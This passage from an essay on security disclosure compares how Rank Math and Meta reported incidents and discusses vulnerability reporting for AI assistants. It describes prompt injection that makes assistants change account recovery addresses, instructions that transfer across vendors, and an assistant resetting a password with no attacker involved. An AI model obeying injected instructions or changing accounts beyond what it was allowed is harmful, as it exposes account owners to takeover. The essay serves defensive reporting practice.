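The owner can use the times to choose a backup from before 28 October and to tell a hosting company which logs to search. The sentence about sign-ins avoids the common phrase "we have no evidence of misuse", which a vendor can truthfully write whether it searched carefully and found nothing or kept no logs.

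The notice also has to reach the owner, but an email may go to the intruder instead if the intruder controls the owner's mailbox. California therefore forbids an email provider from sending the notice to an account whose login details were stolen. A plugin vendor should both email the notice and display it inside WordPress, since an intruder who is still an administrator could dismiss the displayed notice.

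### How Rank Math and Meta compare

The table applies the same list to Rank Math's blog post and Meta's letter to Nebraska's attorney general. The Rank Math column is based on a Search Engine Journal article that summarises the post and quotes only part of it, so the post itself may contain some of the items missing from that column.

| A user needs to know | Rank Math | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| What access existed | Partly. It described a read-only agent with the user's rights, but not that the password itself allowed changes | Yes. It explained the password resets and listed the data an intruder could reach |
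| Who could use it | Partly. It said it didn't store the credentials, but not who could read them in use | Mostly. People who didn't own the accounts could, if the owner had no two-factor authentication |
| From when to when | No dates | Only the end, 31 May. The start date is in Maine's listing |
| What the logs can and can't show | Nothing | Partly. It didn't know what anyone had viewed, but didn't explain why |
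| What the vendor revoked | It paused the agent, with no mention of existing passwords | It cancelled the reset links and made users authenticate again |
| What users must do | Nothing. Waaijer gave the instructions | Change their password, review their settings and turn on two-factor authentication |
| What is still unknown | Nothing | Partly. It called its count an upper bound and explained why |

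Meta's letter is more useful than Rank Math's blog post, perhaps because breach laws prescribe much of what such a letter contains and a lawyer had to sign it. The blog post had no required contents. But Rank Math accepted responsibility for how it had asked for access, while Meta maintained that its tool had worked properly.

Meta's account of the logs leaves open the most important question, which is why Meta may not have known what the intruders viewed. It may not record which messages people open, it may no longer have had the records, or it may not have finished looking. Owners of hijacked accounts would respond differently in each case. They could relax if they knew nobody had opened their messages, but they should warn the people they wrote to if there is no record of whether anyone did. Whittaker asked Meta to clarify this and had received no answer when he published.

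The letter also doesn't mention whether Meta removed email addresses that the attackers had linked to accounts. If those addresses stayed linked, an attacker might have been able to request another reset after the owner changed the password.

Rank Math's most serious omission was not telling owners to delete the passwords. An owner who read only the company's reassurances had no reason to look for them. One sentence giving the password name, "WAP – Rank Math Support Agent", and where to find it would have been enough.

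### Does early detail help attackers?

A vendor may have good reason to withhold some details for a short time if a full notice could teach other people how to repeat the attack. For example, while a faulty plugin is still running on thousands of sites, publishing the exact request that triggers the fault helps attackers more than site owners, most of whom couldn't do anything with it.

Owners usually don't need the information that would help an attacker. Advice to delete a particular password, or the dates of an intrusion, would not help an attacker. Vendors can therefore publish the protective steps immediately and withhold the attack method until most customers have the fix.

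A vendor has much less reason to withhold the method of an attack when attackers already know it. People were sharing videos of the Instagram attack on Telegram, so silence from Meta would mainly have kept the account owners from learning about it. A vendor should check whether people are already sharing its flaw in places like Telegram before it decides what to withhold.

Prompt injection may never be completely fixed, so an embargo that lasts until the attack no longer works in any form could last forever. It is better to set a fixed date for publication and leave out the exact wording of the attack if slightly altered versions would still work. The same text may also work on other companies' assistants, so the finder should warn those companies before publishing.

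Reporting flaws to governments carries a risk too. When the EU was drafting the Cyber Resilience Act, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that a government collection of unfixed flaws would attract spies and thieves. The final law reduces this risk somewhat, because vendors have to report a vulnerability only if someone is already exploiting it, and their early warning doesn't have to explain how to carry out the attack.

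### Reporting flaws that aren't ordinary bugs

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, with a standard report form and agreed rules for researchers. It asks AI companies to accept reports about a broad range of flaws, including safety problems that aren't security bugs, and to promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. It also proposes a shared centre that would pass each report to every company whose products may have the same flaw.

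The centre would help with two problems that CVE and bounties handle badly. Users would have somewhere to report an assistant that reset a password with no attacker involved. And someone who found a hidden instruction that works on assistants from several companies could send one report for the centre to distribute.

The main objection to accepting a wider range of complaints is that it could add to the reports that companies and volunteers already can't handle. At the CVE Program forum, participants described a sharp rise in work as people use AI to look for flaws. Many of the reports are duplicates or false alarms, and some describe flaws that a model made up. Stig Palmquist, who works with maintainers of open-source software, said that long AI-generated reports can make even genuine flaws harder to assess.

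Speakers at the forum recommended short reports with proof, such as a test that demonstrates the flaw. That works well for ordinary bugs, which usually behave the same way each time. It works less well for a language model. Suppose an injected instruction succeeds in 5% of attempts, and the vendor tries it ten times. The chance that every attempt fails is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

More often than not, the vendor would then wrongly conclude that the report was false. The vendor would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

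A report about an assistant should therefore state how many attempts the researcher made and how many succeeded. It should also list the model version, the assistant's tools and permissions, and the function calls it made. The calls matter most for write access, because they show whether the assistant changed the recovery address or only claimed to. With that record, a vendor can investigate a failure that happened only once. It doesn't need the model to repeat the call to check whether its software should have allowed it.
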